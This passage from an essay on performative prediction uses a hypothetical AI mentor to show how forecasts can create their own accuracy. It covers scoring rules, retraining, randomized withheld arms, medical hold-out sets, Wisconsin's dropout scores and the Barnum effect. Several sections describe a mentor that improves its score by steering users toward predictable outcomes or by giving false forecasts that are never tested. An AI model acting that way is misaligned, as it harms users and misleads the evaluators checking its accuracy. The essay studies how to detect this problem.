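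The forecasts can also be *multicalibrated*, meaning calibrated within many overlapping groups as well as overall. Of the young women to whom the mentor gives a 70% chance of finishing, about 70% finish, and the same holds for older men and for people with two children. Perdomo showed that forecasts that pass enough of these calibration tests are also performatively stable, at least for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error.

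However, he also showed how little this can be worth. A simpler, imaginary case makes the reason clear. Suppose that outcomes occur with exactly the probability the mentor announces. If it tells a group of users that they have a 30% chance of finishing, 30% finish, and if it says 85%, then 85% finish. Every possible forecast is calibrated, so calibration tells an observer nothing about the users. Every forecast is also stable. The forecasts differ in their Brier scores:

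| Announced chance | What happens | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% finish | 0.25 |
| 70% | 70% finish | 0.21 |
| 90% | 90% finish | 0.09 |
| 100% | Everyone finishes | 0 |
| 0% | Nobody finishes | 0 |

If each user's chance of success becomes whatever the mentor forecasts, a forecast of 50% leaves the user's future most open but gets the worst score. The mentor could get a perfect score, and perfect discrimination between successes and failures, by tossing a coin for each user and announcing certain success or certain failure. It would get the same score by announcing certain failure for everybody. Rewarding accuracy in this case favours making people predictable and gives no reason to prefer success to failure.

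The example in Perdomo's theorem is almost the same. The true chance is one percentage point higher than the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower when it is above 50%. His forecaster switches at random between 50% and slightly above 50%. The outcome occurs slightly too often after the first forecast and slightly too rarely after the second, and the two errors cancel. Perdomo proved that this forecaster can come as close as one likes to passing every calibration test that doesn't treat almost identical forecasts very differently.

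Yet its squared error is about 0.25, the worst of any fixed forecast in this example. It explains none of the variance, because the outcomes vary as much around its forecasts as they would around their average. Always forecasting 0, or always forecasting 1, would give an error of only 0.01. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) found that a stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model, and they called stability a "vacuous guarantee of performance" in such settings.

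A mentor with enough influence can be well calibrated without knowing anything about its users. Evaluators usually look at discrimination as well, because a mentor that predicts 50% every time wouldn't impress anyone, even if it were calibrated. But an influential mentor can also get good discrimination by treating users differently, as in case A.

### What a reward for accuracy encourages

A *proper scoring rule* scores forecasts so that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Examples include the Brier score and the logarithmic score that developers use to train language models to predict text. The guarantee depends on the assumption that the forecaster cannot influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) traces this assumption to a 1956 paper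 by McCarthy, which states it explicitly.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world when their forecasts can affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues generalized this result. They call a forecast honest if it matches the forecaster's beliefs after making it. Under broad conditions, when the forecast's influence varies smoothly, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never honest unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

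They also calculated how large the distortion can be. If a one-point change in the forecast of a yes-or-no outcome moves the true chance by $\alpha$ points, the forecast with the best Brier score can be wrong by up to $\alpha/2$. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, that is 10 percentage points. Their simulations reached this limit for values of $\alpha$ up to 0.5. They also generated random patterns of influence over five possible outcomes. In the 948 they could solve, the average distortion was equivalent to moving about 7 points of probability from one outcome to another.

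A different scoring rule can help only in some cases. For yes-or-no forecasts, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules under which the best-scoring forecast is as close to honest as one wants, if the forecast's influence on the outcome has a known limit. But these rules make the stakes very uneven, so a human expert might stand to gain millions of dollars for accuracy when the true chance is near two-thirds and a few cents when it is near one-half. The researchers also proved that no proper scoring rule can bring the distortion arbitrarily close to zero when there are three or more possible outcomes.

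Another idea is to ask for forecasts of chances that the forecaster can't affect. Suppose a mentor's opinion matters only because it affects which project the user takes on. The mentor could state the chance that the user finishes a long project if they take one on, and separately the chance that they finish a short one if they take that on instead. Neither chance depends on what the mentor says. Boeken and colleagues show that these conditional forecasts give the forecaster a fixed target, but that the usual scoring rules still fail to reward the forecaster for stating the true chances.

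Suppose a user would finish a long project 50% of the time and a short one 95% of the time, and will try the long one if the mentor says they have a reasonable chance of finishing it. If the mentor honestly forecasts 50%, the user tries the long project and the mentor's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the mentor instead forecasts 10%, the user picks the short project and the mentor's expected score improves to 0.0475. Nobody tests the false forecast, because the user never starts the long project.

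These results apply to a forecaster that chooses its forecasts to improve its score and takes its own influence into account. Developers could instead train a mentor on past outcomes, treating them as fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated training of this kind can lead to honest forecasts without rewarding the forecaster for steering people. But the mentor still has influence, and when several honest forecasts are possible, the one it ends up with depends on where it started.

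### Does retraining correct the mistake?

Operators who notice bad forecasts usually update the model with newer data. Whether this undoes the harm from a forecast depends on how long the forecast's effect on the user lasts.

Suppose a user would finish 60% of their projects if left alone, but the mentor initially forecasts 20% and treats them accordingly. The user then finishes 40%, halfway between their own rate and the forecast. The mentor updates its forecast to 40%, and the process repeats.

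If the influence is temporary, the user's own rate stays at 60%, and each new forecast shifts their behavior from that same starting point. If the influence is permanent, each result becomes the user's own rate for the next round.

| Round | Forecast, temporary influence | Result | Forecast, permanent influence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
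| 3 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With temporary influence, the error halves every round and the user returns to 60%. With permanent influence, the forecast and the result both settle at 40% after one round. The mentor is accurate from then on, and further retraining will not reveal that the user used to finish 60%. Someone reading the record would see a forecast of 20%, a result of 40%, and then forecasts that match the results. They would probably conclude that the first forecast was too low and that retraining fixed it.

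If the same mentor had started with a forecast of 90%, a permanent effect would have left the user at 75%, and the mentor would have been just as accurate. When the effect is only partly permanent, with half of each change lasting, the user settles at about 47%.

Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem covers temporary influence. It gives a condition under which repeated retraining always reaches the same stable model, whatever the starting point:

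$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The *sensitivity* $\varepsilon$ is how far the data can move when the model's settings change by one unit. The number $\gamma$ describes how sharply the error rises as the settings move away from their best values, and $\beta$ limits how much the slope of the error can change when the data or the settings change. If $\theta_k$ is the model after $k$ rounds, then

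$$\lVert\theta_k - \theta_{\text{PS}}\rVert \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^k \lVert\theta_0 - \theta_{\text{PS}}\rVert$$

For squared error and a single forecast, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the condition is that a one-point change in the forecast moves the result by less than one point. In the temporary version of the example, a one-point change moves the result by half a point, so the distance halves each time, as in the table.

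If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose that everyone whose forecast chance of success is below 50% succeeds and everyone else fails. If a mentor starts by forecasting failure, people succeed. After retraining, it forecasts success, so people fail, and the cycle repeats. Strong influence can also make the final forecast depend on the first one, even without any permanent change in people. On the response curve for the newspaper and the bank, a forecast that the newspaper keeps updating will drift towards 10% if it starts below 60% and towards 90% if it starts above.

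Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a good result either. Suppose the chance of finishing is 10% plus 0.8 times the forecast. Retraining then leads to a forecast of 50% from any starting point, with a Brier score of 0.25. The mentor would have got a better score, 0.10, if it had always forecast 0% or always forecast 100%. This is a simple version of a problem Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic identified, in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

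The theorem also assumes that earlier models have no lasting effects. Kehrenberg and colleagues write that the environment always reacts to a model as if it were the first one anybody had used. This may be reasonable for drivers choosing a route, who can ignore yesterday's traffic forecast, but it is less reasonable for a person who has spent a year on short tasks. Researchers have since studied *stateful* versions, in which tomorrow's data depend on today's data as well as on the model. Brown and colleagues (2022) proved that retraining still converges in this setting under a stronger condition on sensitivity, according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner. But convergence means only that forecasts and outcomes have stopped changing. In the permanent version of the example, they stop after one round, at a rate different from the user's original one.

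Whether the temporary or the permanent version is closer to the truth is an empirical question. Evidence that teachers' effects tend to fade supports the temporary version for a pupil who changes teacher every year. The effect of a criminal record looks more like the permanent version.

### Learning from people who went along with the forecast

The theory so far assumes the mentor has outcome data for everyone it might advise. In practice, a service builds its model from existing users and applies it to new ones. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when both groups react to the forecasts.

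In the worst case they analyse, which they call an *empirical echo chamber*, existing users fulfil the forecasts and new users defy them. This could happen with a mentor if only the people who accept its descriptions stay with the service, while newcomers resent being described. The model would look better with each round of retraining on existing users, then do badly with new ones.

Rodemann and colleagues derive limits on how much worse a model can be than it appears. One part of the limit shrinks as the sample grows. Another depends on the share of the sample that reacted to the forecasts, and it disappears only if that share falls towards zero, however many people the service has. They describe this as a trade-off between changing people and learning about them.

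The researchers estimated how large the problem could be using German labour market records for 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. After 14 days, 1,816 of them, or 3%, differed in at least one recorded feature. Records of real forecasts are usually unavailable, so the researchers treated these changes as if a job centre's forecasts had caused them. They then calculated, with 95% confidence, that a retrained model's error on the wider population would exceed its error on the sample by at most 0.30 on a logarithmic scale. That is a large gap, since always predicting 50% gives an error of 0.69 on the same scale. The 3% who changed accounted for 0.29 of the gap, and ordinary sampling for the other 0.01. The 0.30 is an upper limit under very general assumptions, and the real gap may be far smaller.

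Two recommendations follow from their proofs. The first is to forecast for new people with the model fitted before anyone had reacted, because it has the tightest guarantee. The second is to use the later data to estimate how strongly people respond to forecasts. Despite its guarantee, the first model may rest on too little evidence to be accurate. A mentor could similarly keep the original intake answers instead of overwriting them with each new profile, because those answers, though limited, are the only evidence about the person that the mentor had no part in producing.

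## Which tests can tell a discovered trait from one the mentor produced?

Cases A and B left the same record because the mentor always treated people according to its labels. Telling the cases apart requires finding out what happens to similar users when the mentor doesn't act on its labels.

### Withholding the label and swapping the treatment

Suppose the service labels its next users as before but divides them at random into three groups, or *arms*. In one arm the mentor acts on the labels as usual. In the *withheld arm* the service records the labels but withholds them from the mentor, who treats everyone the same. In the *swapped arm* the "non-finishers" get the well-planned projects and detailed feedback, while the "finishers" get vague projects and little feedback. For each arm, the table gives the share of "finishers" who finish, then the share of "non-finishers" who do.

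| | Usual | Withheld | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A (the mentor made the difference) | 80% / 30% | 60% / 60% | 30% / 80% |
| Case B (the difference was already there) | 80% / 30% | 80% / 30% | 80% / 30% |
| Mixed case | 80% / 30% | 65% / 50% | 45% / 65% |

In case A, the gap disappears when the mentor ignores the labels and reverses when the mentor acts against them. In case B, the gap stays the same whatever the mentor does.

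In the mixed case, good treatment adds 15 percentage points to anyone's chance of finishing and poor treatment subtracts 20. The withheld arm has a gap of 15 points, so 15 of the usual 50 points, or 30%, existed before the mentor's treatment, which produced the other 35.

The swapped arm can give the same answer without the withheld one. Write $g$ for the gap that was there beforehand and $h$ for the gap that the treatment adds. The usual arm shows $g + h = 50$. Swapping the treatment turns $h$ around, so the swapped arm shows $g - h = -20$. Averaging the two gives

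$$g = \frac{50 + (-20)}{2} = 15$$

This works only if the effects add up, meaning that good treatment helps both groups equally and poor treatment hurts both equally.

Fifty users of each label in the withheld arm are enough to tell case A from case B. The margin of error on the gap is then under 20 points, small enough to distinguish a gap of 0 from a gap of 50. Measuring the 15-point gap in the mixed case to within about 6 points would take 500 users of each label.

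Outcomes are *exposed* if the mentor told the user its inference or acted on it, and *withheld* if the service recorded the inference but kept it from having any effect, as in the withheld arm. *Mental AI* (2026), a preprint by R. S. Kim on systems that infer people's mental states, predicts that such inferences will agree better with exposed outcomes than with independently measured ones. Kim treats this as an open question and writes that if exposure makes no difference across domains, the worry that inferences produce their own accuracy would be much weaker.

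### Evidence from before the mentor, and sealed forecasts

Many services won't run a three-arm trial. The easiest alternative is to check records from before the mentor's first contact with the user. If the user had already dropped eight of ten long projects by then, the mentor didn't cause that.

Someone else may have shaped a user's old records, as when a pupil's marks reflect what earlier teachers expected. The records also show only what the user was like before meeting the mentor. If the gap between two groups was 15 points before they met the mentor and is 50 now, the mentor may have widened it, or it may have been widening anyway. Only a comparison with similar people who never met the mentor could settle that.

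A *sealed prediction* tests the model against later events. For example, a program records that a user has a 30% chance of finishing a long project, and someone else stores the dated forecast, which nobody opens until the project ends. Grunberg and Modigliani called this a private prediction. It measures how well the model can predict what people do when it has not influenced them.

The sealed forecast must be hidden from both the user and whoever sets the user's tasks. This is hardly possible for a human mentor, who can't forget their own opinion. It is possible for a service like Day, because one language model wrote the profiles and another talked with users, so the researchers could have withheld the profiles from the second model. The user must also get a long project at some point, or the forecast can't be tested.

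The profile's date also matters. A profile that updates after every chat gradually incorporates what has happened, so anyone who compares it with the year's events in December is checking a description written partly after those events.

### Separating what the mentor says from what it does

A withheld arm shows how much the mentor changed, but not how. Kim (2026), in *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?*, proposes a ladder of three conditions: the system makes an inference without showing it, shows it without acting on it, or uses it to decide on an intervention. The difference between the first two conditions is the effect of being told the inference. The genetic-risk experiments isolated this effect by randomly choosing which result each person was told.

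The ladder leaves out one combination, which is acting on an inference without showing it. Google DeepMind's trial tested roughly this. Suppose the "non-finishers" in some imaginary service finish at these rates:

| | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary treatment | 50% | 55% |
| Treated as a "non-finisher" | 30% | 25% |

If users on the top rung also know their label, the ladder gives 50%, 55% and 25%. It leaves out users who get the treatment without knowing their label, whose figure is 30%. The treatment therefore lowers the figure by 30 points among users who know their label, but by only 20 among those who don't. Without the missing group, the ladder can't show that the effect of telling users their label depends on how they are treated. Telling them raises the figure by 5 points when they have a fair chance to prove the mentor wrong, and lowers it by 5 when they don't.

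In the preprint, Kim also suggests delaying disclosure for some users. A service could tell half its users in January and the other half in July, so the second group provides a comparison for six months and everyone is eventually told.

### Random decisions within one person's year

The designs so far compare groups, but a user may reasonably ask whether the label is true of them in particular. To test this, a mentor could toss a coin before each of that user's assignments, giving a detailed plan on heads and a vague one on tails. The user's characteristics are then the same on average under both treatments.

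If the user finishes eight of ten planned assignments and three of ten vague ones, the difference is 50 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 38. The plan probably helps, but the margin is too wide to tell by how much. The record also contradicts "does not finish things", because the user usually finishes planned assignments.

Detecting smaller effects takes far more assignments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 40%, the mentor would need about 94 assignments of each kind. Nobody does that many long projects, so the method suits decisions that come up every day, such as whether to send a reminder or which question to ask first.

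### What blind assessors can and can't do

An assessor who knows the label can bias the result, as Pellegrini and Hicks's testers seem to have done. Kim makes the same point about clinicians, whose later judgement is not independent if they already know the model's classification.

Keeping assessors blind removes bias from the measurement, but it doesn't undo any change the mentor produced in the user. In case A, an assessor who didn't know the labels would still find that 80% of "finishers" and 30% of "non-finishers" finished, because those are the actual rates.

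### Forecasts that come true despite the mentor

Some outcomes are still informative even though the mentor could influence them. If a mentor forecasts failure and then does everything it can to prevent it, a failure is stronger evidence of a discovered trait than it would be if the mentor had given up.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a user has a lasting difficulty with long projects, and that with vague instructions and no feedback, 95% of people with the difficulty fail, as do 90% of people without it. A failure then raises the probability that the user has the difficulty only from 50% to 51%. If good support lowers those failure rates to 50% and 20%, a failure raises the probability to 71%.

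A success with good support lowers the probability of the difficulty to 38%, which is far from ruling it out. Evaluators who check only whether the forecast matched the outcome would still count the forecast as wrong, penalizing a mentor that helps and rewarding one that gives up.

### Recovering the mentor's influence from existing records

Sometimes nobody ran an experiment, but the service has kept its old forecasts. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, worked out when such records are enough. They want to know

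$$M(x,\hat{y}) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid X = x,\ \text{do}(\hat{Y} = \hat{y})\,]$$

which is the average outcome for people with characteristics $x$ if someone gave them the prediction $\hat{y}$, whatever the model would have predicted. Knowing this function would show how a "non-finisher" would do with a "finisher's" forecast.

"Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions" proves that ordinary records can't show whether a prediction influenced the outcome if the model always gives the same prediction to people with the same characteristics. Each kind of person then appears with only one prediction, as in cases A and B. The paper also identifies three conditions under which the records are enough.

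One test is to add random noise to each forecast, so that similar people get different forecasts and their outcomes can be compared. The data then support conclusions about a new model only if the old model had some chance of giving each person the forecast the new one would give. In simulations based on census data, a little noise was enough with 200,000 records. With 5,000 records, errors grew as the new model's forecasts moved further from the old ones, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend changing a model gradually. They also note the practical objection that a lender that randomised its credit forecasts would be charging people partly random interest rates.

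Another condition is that the model is more complicated than the real relationship between characteristics and outcomes. Suppose a mentor's forecast follows a curve, $\hat{y} = 0.5x^2 + 0.2x$, while the characteristic $x$ affects the outcome directly only in a straight line. If the outcome is $y = 0.4x + 0.3\hat{y}$, the records will show

$$y = 0.46x + 0.15x^2$$

An analyst who knows that the direct effect is a straight line can attribute all the curvature to the forecast. Dividing 0.15 by 0.5 then gives 0.3, the correct size of the forecast's influence. But if the direct effect were curved, the same records could have come from a mentor with no influence. The method therefore requires knowing the shape of the direct effect in advance, which is difficult when studying human motivation.

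The remaining condition applies when the model sorts people into categories by a cut-off. People just above and just below it are nearly identical but get different labels. If other influences change smoothly at the cut-off, a jump in outcomes there shows the label's effect. Extending the result to people far from the cut-off also requires the label to have the same effect on everyone.

All three conditions depend on the service having logged its predictions. They also assume that a prediction about one person doesn't affect anyone else, and that predictions change outcomes without changing the characteristics the model uses. A mentor that rewrites its profile from conversations it has steered violates that last assumption. In simulations where none of the conditions held, forecasts about a new model were worse with the old predictions as an extra input than without them.

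### Hold-out sets in medicine

Medicine has a practical version of the withheld arm because treatment prompted by its risk scores distorts the data used to refit them. Blood pressure is one input to QRISK3, a British cardiovascular risk score. A high score may lead a doctor to prescribe drugs that lower blood pressure, and fewer of those patients then fall ill. If researchers refit the score to these patients, high blood pressure will look less dangerous than it is. The new score could then lead doctors to treat too few people.

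In 2021, Liley and colleagues briefly suggested withholding the score for a random part of the population and refitting the model on those people only. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues developed the idea in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (2022). Patients in the *hold-out set* still get ordinary medical care, but their doctors don't see a score.

The main question is how many people to hold out. With too few, the next score is inaccurate for everybody. With too many, a lot of patients go without a useful score. If $n$ of $N$ people are in the hold-out set, the total cost is

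$$\ell(n) = k_1 n + k_2(n)\,(N - n)$$

where $k_1$ is the average cost for a patient without a score and $k_2(n)$ is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from $n$ held-out cases. The second cost falls as $n$ grows, but more and more slowly.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied this to ASPRE, a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that aspirin can help prevent. They imagined refitting the score every five years in a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year. Using published figures and synthetic data, they estimated that the best hold-out set would contain 10,271 of the 400,000 pregnancies, or about 2.6%. A second method gave 13,313, with almost the same expected number of cases, so the exact size matters little in this range. Under common assumptions, the best size grows with the square root of the population, so a service with a hundred times as many users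 needs to hold out only ten times as many.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reject the seemingly easier option of using patients who received a high score but no treatment. A doctor who leaves a high-scoring patient untreated may have a good reason that isn't in the records, so these patients can differ from the rest. Even the original data can have this problem. Some of the women whose pregnancy data went into the first ASPRE score may have taken aspirin because their doctors were already worried.

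A mentor that helps a user finish by checking in every Friday could make the same mistake. If it were retrained on the new record, it would label the user a "finisher" and stop checking in. Withholding the profile from the mentor for a few users would show what happens without the Friday messages.

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems via Causal Domain Shift* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) corrects for performative effects by treating the introduction of a decision-support system as a change in what causes the outcomes. A correction needs a baseline, and Kim cites this work for the point that evaluators must compare the system with a clearly defined alternative policy.

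### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's public schools provide a large test of a label's influence. In 2012 the state introduced the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated each middle school pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time, using over 40 facts about the pupil and their school. It then labelled the pupil low, moderate or high risk. The state advised schools to attend to high-risk pupils first.

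Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, followed about 215,000 pupils who had received predictions in eighth grade. Nearly 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% at moderate risk and fewer than 70% at high risk. The predictions consistently understated pupils' chances of graduating on time, but they ranked pupils well, with a discrimination score of 0.80.

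Like the mentor's record, those figures don't show whether the labels influenced anyone, so the researchers looked for jumps in graduation rates at the cut-offs. For most pupils, a score below about 0.755 meant high risk and one slightly above it meant moderate risk.

Perdomo and colleagues write that a high-risk label "ought to be a self-negating prophecy", because it should bring the pupil extra help. They estimate that moving from moderate to high risk raised the graduation rate by 4.8 points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6), and that moving from low to moderate raised it by 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Both estimates are in the expected direction, but both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect.

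Either way, the labels probably didn't create the difference they described. Even if both effects were at the worst ends of their intervals, together they would lower graduation by only 4.7 points, while the gap between low-risk and high-risk pupils was at least 27 points. Wisconsin looks much more like case B than case A. But the comparison is reliable only near the cut-offs, and teachers may treat a pupil with a score of 0.3 differently from one with 0.75.

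It is harder to say why the effect was so small. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores. Perhaps the help didn't work, or most pupils never got any. A mentor's log should therefore include each inference and the action that followed it.

Even when a test shows that the label didn't create the difference, the difference may not lie in the pupil. Perdomo and colleagues found that facts about schools and districts, such as their size, budget and poverty, identified future dropouts almost as well as the full set of facts. Among pupils in similar schools, test scores and other individual facts were only weakly related to graduation. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. A pupil labelled "high-risk" was often at a struggling school, and might have been labelled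 differently at another school.

### No mentor is neutral

Someone has to choose a default treatment for the withheld arm. If the default is short tasks for everyone, nobody finishes a long project, and the test can't detect even the real difference in case B.

A less obvious problem arises when people differ in what they need. Suppose that "finishers" finish 80% of projects however the mentor treats them, while "non-finishers" finish 80% with a detailed plan and 30% without one. Under the usual treatment, only finishers get plans, so the record is again 80% and 30%. If the withheld arm gives everyone a plan, both groups finish 80%, and the mentor seems to have produced the difference. If it gives nobody a plan, the result is 80% and 30%, and the mentor seems to have discovered it. Averaging the usual and swapped arms suggests that a 25-point gap existed beforehand, but the gap is 0 points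 when everyone gets a plan and 50 when nobody does.

*Mental AI* accepts that no single comparison is right for every purpose. Different questions call for comparison with a mentor that makes no inference, one that keeps several possibilities open, one that follows a different inference, or one under human control. The best reply to the objection is to include the treatment in the claim. "Finishes 30% of long projects without a plan and 80% with one" has a definite truth value, which "does not finish long projects" lacks here, and any of these comparisons can test part of it. Medical researchers do something similar when they define a patient's risk as the risk under ordinary care without the score.

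### Effects that last, and labels that leak

Random assignment works best with people whom the mentor hasn't yet affected. Suppose the service in case A starts its withheld arm after treating "finishers" and "non-finishers" differently for a year, and half of the effect has become permanent. Under ordinary treatment, the "finishers" now finish 70% and the "non-finishers" 45%. The mentor produced the entire 25-point gap, but in the trial it would look like a difference that existed before the mentor treated them differently.

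Assigning treatments to one person by coin toss has the same problem, because last week's vague assignment may still be lowering the user's confidence this week. The mentor can leave gaps between treatments, or run each one for a month and ignore the first two weeks. Neither helps if the effect never fades. A service can avoid the problem by putting some new users in the withheld arm from their first day.

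Labels can also affect held-out patients, because doctors who use a risk score for years may learn what influences it and use that knowledge with patients who have no score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest having some doctors see only held-out patients. If it is ethical, researchers could also give those patients a score based on expert opinion alone and not tell doctors which kind of score they are seeing.

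With a chatbot, the service can leave the profile out of what the model reads, but the model may still form the same impression during the conversation, as Day did when a participant gave short answers. A trial like this measures the effect of the stored profile but not the effect of impressions formed during the conversation. To limit that effect, the service can set the tasks by a fixed schedule. It can also show outsiders the mentor's opening messages and ask them to guess each user's label. If they do better than chance, the messages reflect the label.

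Leaks usually make the model look more accurate than it is. If the mentor in case A unintentionally treats "non-finishers" in the withheld arm slightly worse, a gap will appear that looks like a discovered trait.

### Is it fair to treat people against their labels?

The swapped arm gives some people worse treatment than they would otherwise get. The service can avoid this by treating some "non-finishers" like "finishers" and leaving the "finishers" alone. The finishing rate of these "non-finishers" rises from 30% to 80% in case A and stays at 30% in case B. In the mixed case it rises to 65%, which is 15 points below the rate for "finishers" under the same treatment. Those 15 points are the size of the earlier gap. Rosenthal and Jacobson likewise raised only favourable expectations at Oak School. A false description of the user could also do harm, but the mentor can avoid giving one by changing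 the tasks without describing the user.

A user who really can't manage a long project may still fail at one and feel worse. The service can ask for consent beforehand and let users switch back. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues add that refusing to hold anyone out also does harm, since everyone then gets an inaccurate score. They concede that if it is unacceptable for even one person to go without a score, doctors must accept a less accurate one. They find hold-out sets easier to justify for something like tooth decay, and most of a mentor's decisions about projects are closer to that than to pre-eclampsia.

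### Which version of the person is the result about?

The user may change during a careful trial. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reduce this problem for populations by drawing each hold-out set just before the next update, so that it resembles the patients who will get the new score. A service could keep a small withheld arm running and replace its members regularly.

A claim about one user needs to include the date it applies to. Giving the user several long projects now, with ordinary support, can show that they finish 40% of them, but not whether they would have finished 60% in January, before the mentor started setting short tasks. The best evidence about that earlier rate is how similar users did in a withheld arm that began the same month, and it gives only a probability for this user.

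## Does the person's own agreement show that the model was right?

A mentor that can't run a trial can still ask the user. If it says "you are too hard on yourself" and he answers "yes, that's me", his answer seems to support the claim, because he has known himself for longer than the mentor has. But people also agree with descriptions for reasons unrelated to how well the mentor understands them.

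### A description that fits everyone

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), Forer, a clinical psychologist, describes a trick he played on his introductory psychology class. The 39 students filled in a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and ambitions. A week later, each got a typed personality sketch with their name on it, but all the sketches were identical. Forer had taken most of the 13 statements from an astrology book he found at a newsstand, including "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" and "Security is one of your major goals in life".

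The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 to 5. Sixteen gave it a 5, eighteen a 4, four a 3 and one a 2, for an average of 4.26. On average, they accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. They were even less critical of the questionnaire, which only one student rated below 4. The student who rated the sketch lowest accepted only five statements but still gave the questionnaire a 4.

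The students may have been right about themselves. All but one of them agreed that they tended to be self-critical, and most people are. Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, a review of later experiments, argue that people accept many of these statements because the statements do fit. But Forer's sketch didn't depend on the students' questionnaire answers. A person's agreement can therefore be good evidence that a statement is true without being evidence that the mentor has learned anything about that person in particular.

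Most later studies found that people rate a sketch as more accurate if the experimenter says it is "for you", and that they prefer favourable sketches. They accept unfavourable ones more readily from someone of high status. It made little difference whether the sketch supposedly came from a computer or a psychologist. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reported that people found made-up AI predictions more valid, personal, reliable and useful when they were positive. A favourable memory summary with the user's name at the top has most of the features that raised these ratings.

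Dickson and Kelly also warn that clients' praise can encourage clinicians to be vague, because clients may reward a general interpretation more than an accurate and specific one. Training a chatbot on its users' approval could have the same effect.

Better questions get more informative answers. When Greene asked students whether a vague sketch described them as unique individuals, they recognised that it would fit their classmates just as well. Greene and colleagues also gave students their real personality test results alongside a reversed version and asked them to pick their own. Senior and graduate students did this reliably. Second-year students failed in a first small experiment but succeeded in another. In that experiment, they were better at recognising their results on an aptitude test than on the personality test.

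Agreement with even a specific claim is weaker evidence that the claim is true when the mentor has made it persuasively. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and people agree with 80% of true claims about themselves and 20% of false ones. Agreement then raises the probability to 80%. If the mentor sounds so confident that people agree with 50% of false claims, and still with 80% of true ones, agreement raises the probability to only 62%.

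Delaney and Woodyard found this kind of influence in 1974. They gave people an astrological profile that described them as either high or low in dominance and liking for change, and then a personality questionnaire. Those with the "high" profile rated themselves higher. Dickson and Kelly call this a self-fulfilling prophecy "on an intellectual level", since nobody checked whether the participants behaved differently. The self-ratings that people revised after seeing ASPECT's scores also don't show whether their behavior changed.

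### When the yardstick moves

A self-rating can also change because the person has started to use the scale differently. *Response-Shift Bias* (Howard, 1980) describes how a programme can change the standard by which participants judge themselves.

For example, a user rates his persistence at 4 out of 5 in January. Over six months a mentor shows him how much work a long project takes, and he becomes more persistent. In June he gives himself a 3, because he now knows what a 5 would look like. By that stricter standard he would have given himself a 2 in January. He has improved by a point, but his rating has fallen by a point.

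A mentor's label can make the mentor seem right by changing the standard a user applies to himself. If a mentor teaches a user that rereading emails and feeling restless on Sunday evenings are signs of anxiety, the user may raise his rating of his own anxiety from 2 to 4 although he feels and behaves exactly as before. The higher rating will then seem to confirm the mentor's claim that he is anxious.

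Howard points out that even a true experiment can give the wrong answer. If a mentor tells a random half of its users that they are anxious, only that half learns to use the word in the new way. Comparing the halves would show that the mentor caused the difference in ratings, but not whether it made people more anxious or taught them to call more things anxiety.

Howard recommends asking people afterwards to rate how they were at the start, so that they judge both dates by the same standard. *Retrospective Pretest* reports that Howard and colleagues found these later ratings more accurate when people had known too little at the start to judge themselves. In *An Empirical Evaluation Of The Retrospective Pretest*, the method also agreed better with an objective measure of change than ordinary before-and-after ratings did. Describing each point on the scale explicitly made the shift smaller.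 For example, "I reread most emails at least three times" is harder to reinterpret than "I am an anxious person".

Kelly warns against assuming that the retrospective rating is the accurate one. It tends to be lower, which makes a programme look more effective, so the people running the programme are tempted to favour it.

Memory is also a problem. Three weeks after revealing the trick, Forer asked his students to write down the ratings they had given, on the pretext that he had erased their names. Of the 32 who were present, 16 had rated the sketch 5, but only 8 remembered doing so. Nobody remembered a higher rating than they had given. Forer thought they were protecting their pride. A user who has accepted that he is anxious might likewise remember January as more anxious than it was. If so, his retrospective rating would reflect the mentor's claim and couldn't be used to test it.

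### What can change when a mentor calls someone anxious

Kim's preprint *Mental AI* offers a way to sort out these possibilities by separating two kinds of criterion. An *external criterion*, such as body temperature or repayment of a loan, means the same thing whether or not the person accepts the model's description. A *reflexive criterion* is partly produced by the person's own interpretation or way of expressing himself, as when he rates his anxiety or writes about what a relationship means to him. Kim treats these as two ends of a range, with a clinician's rating somewhere in between. A mentor can influence either kind, but a count of finished projects means the same thing whatever the user thinks of himself.

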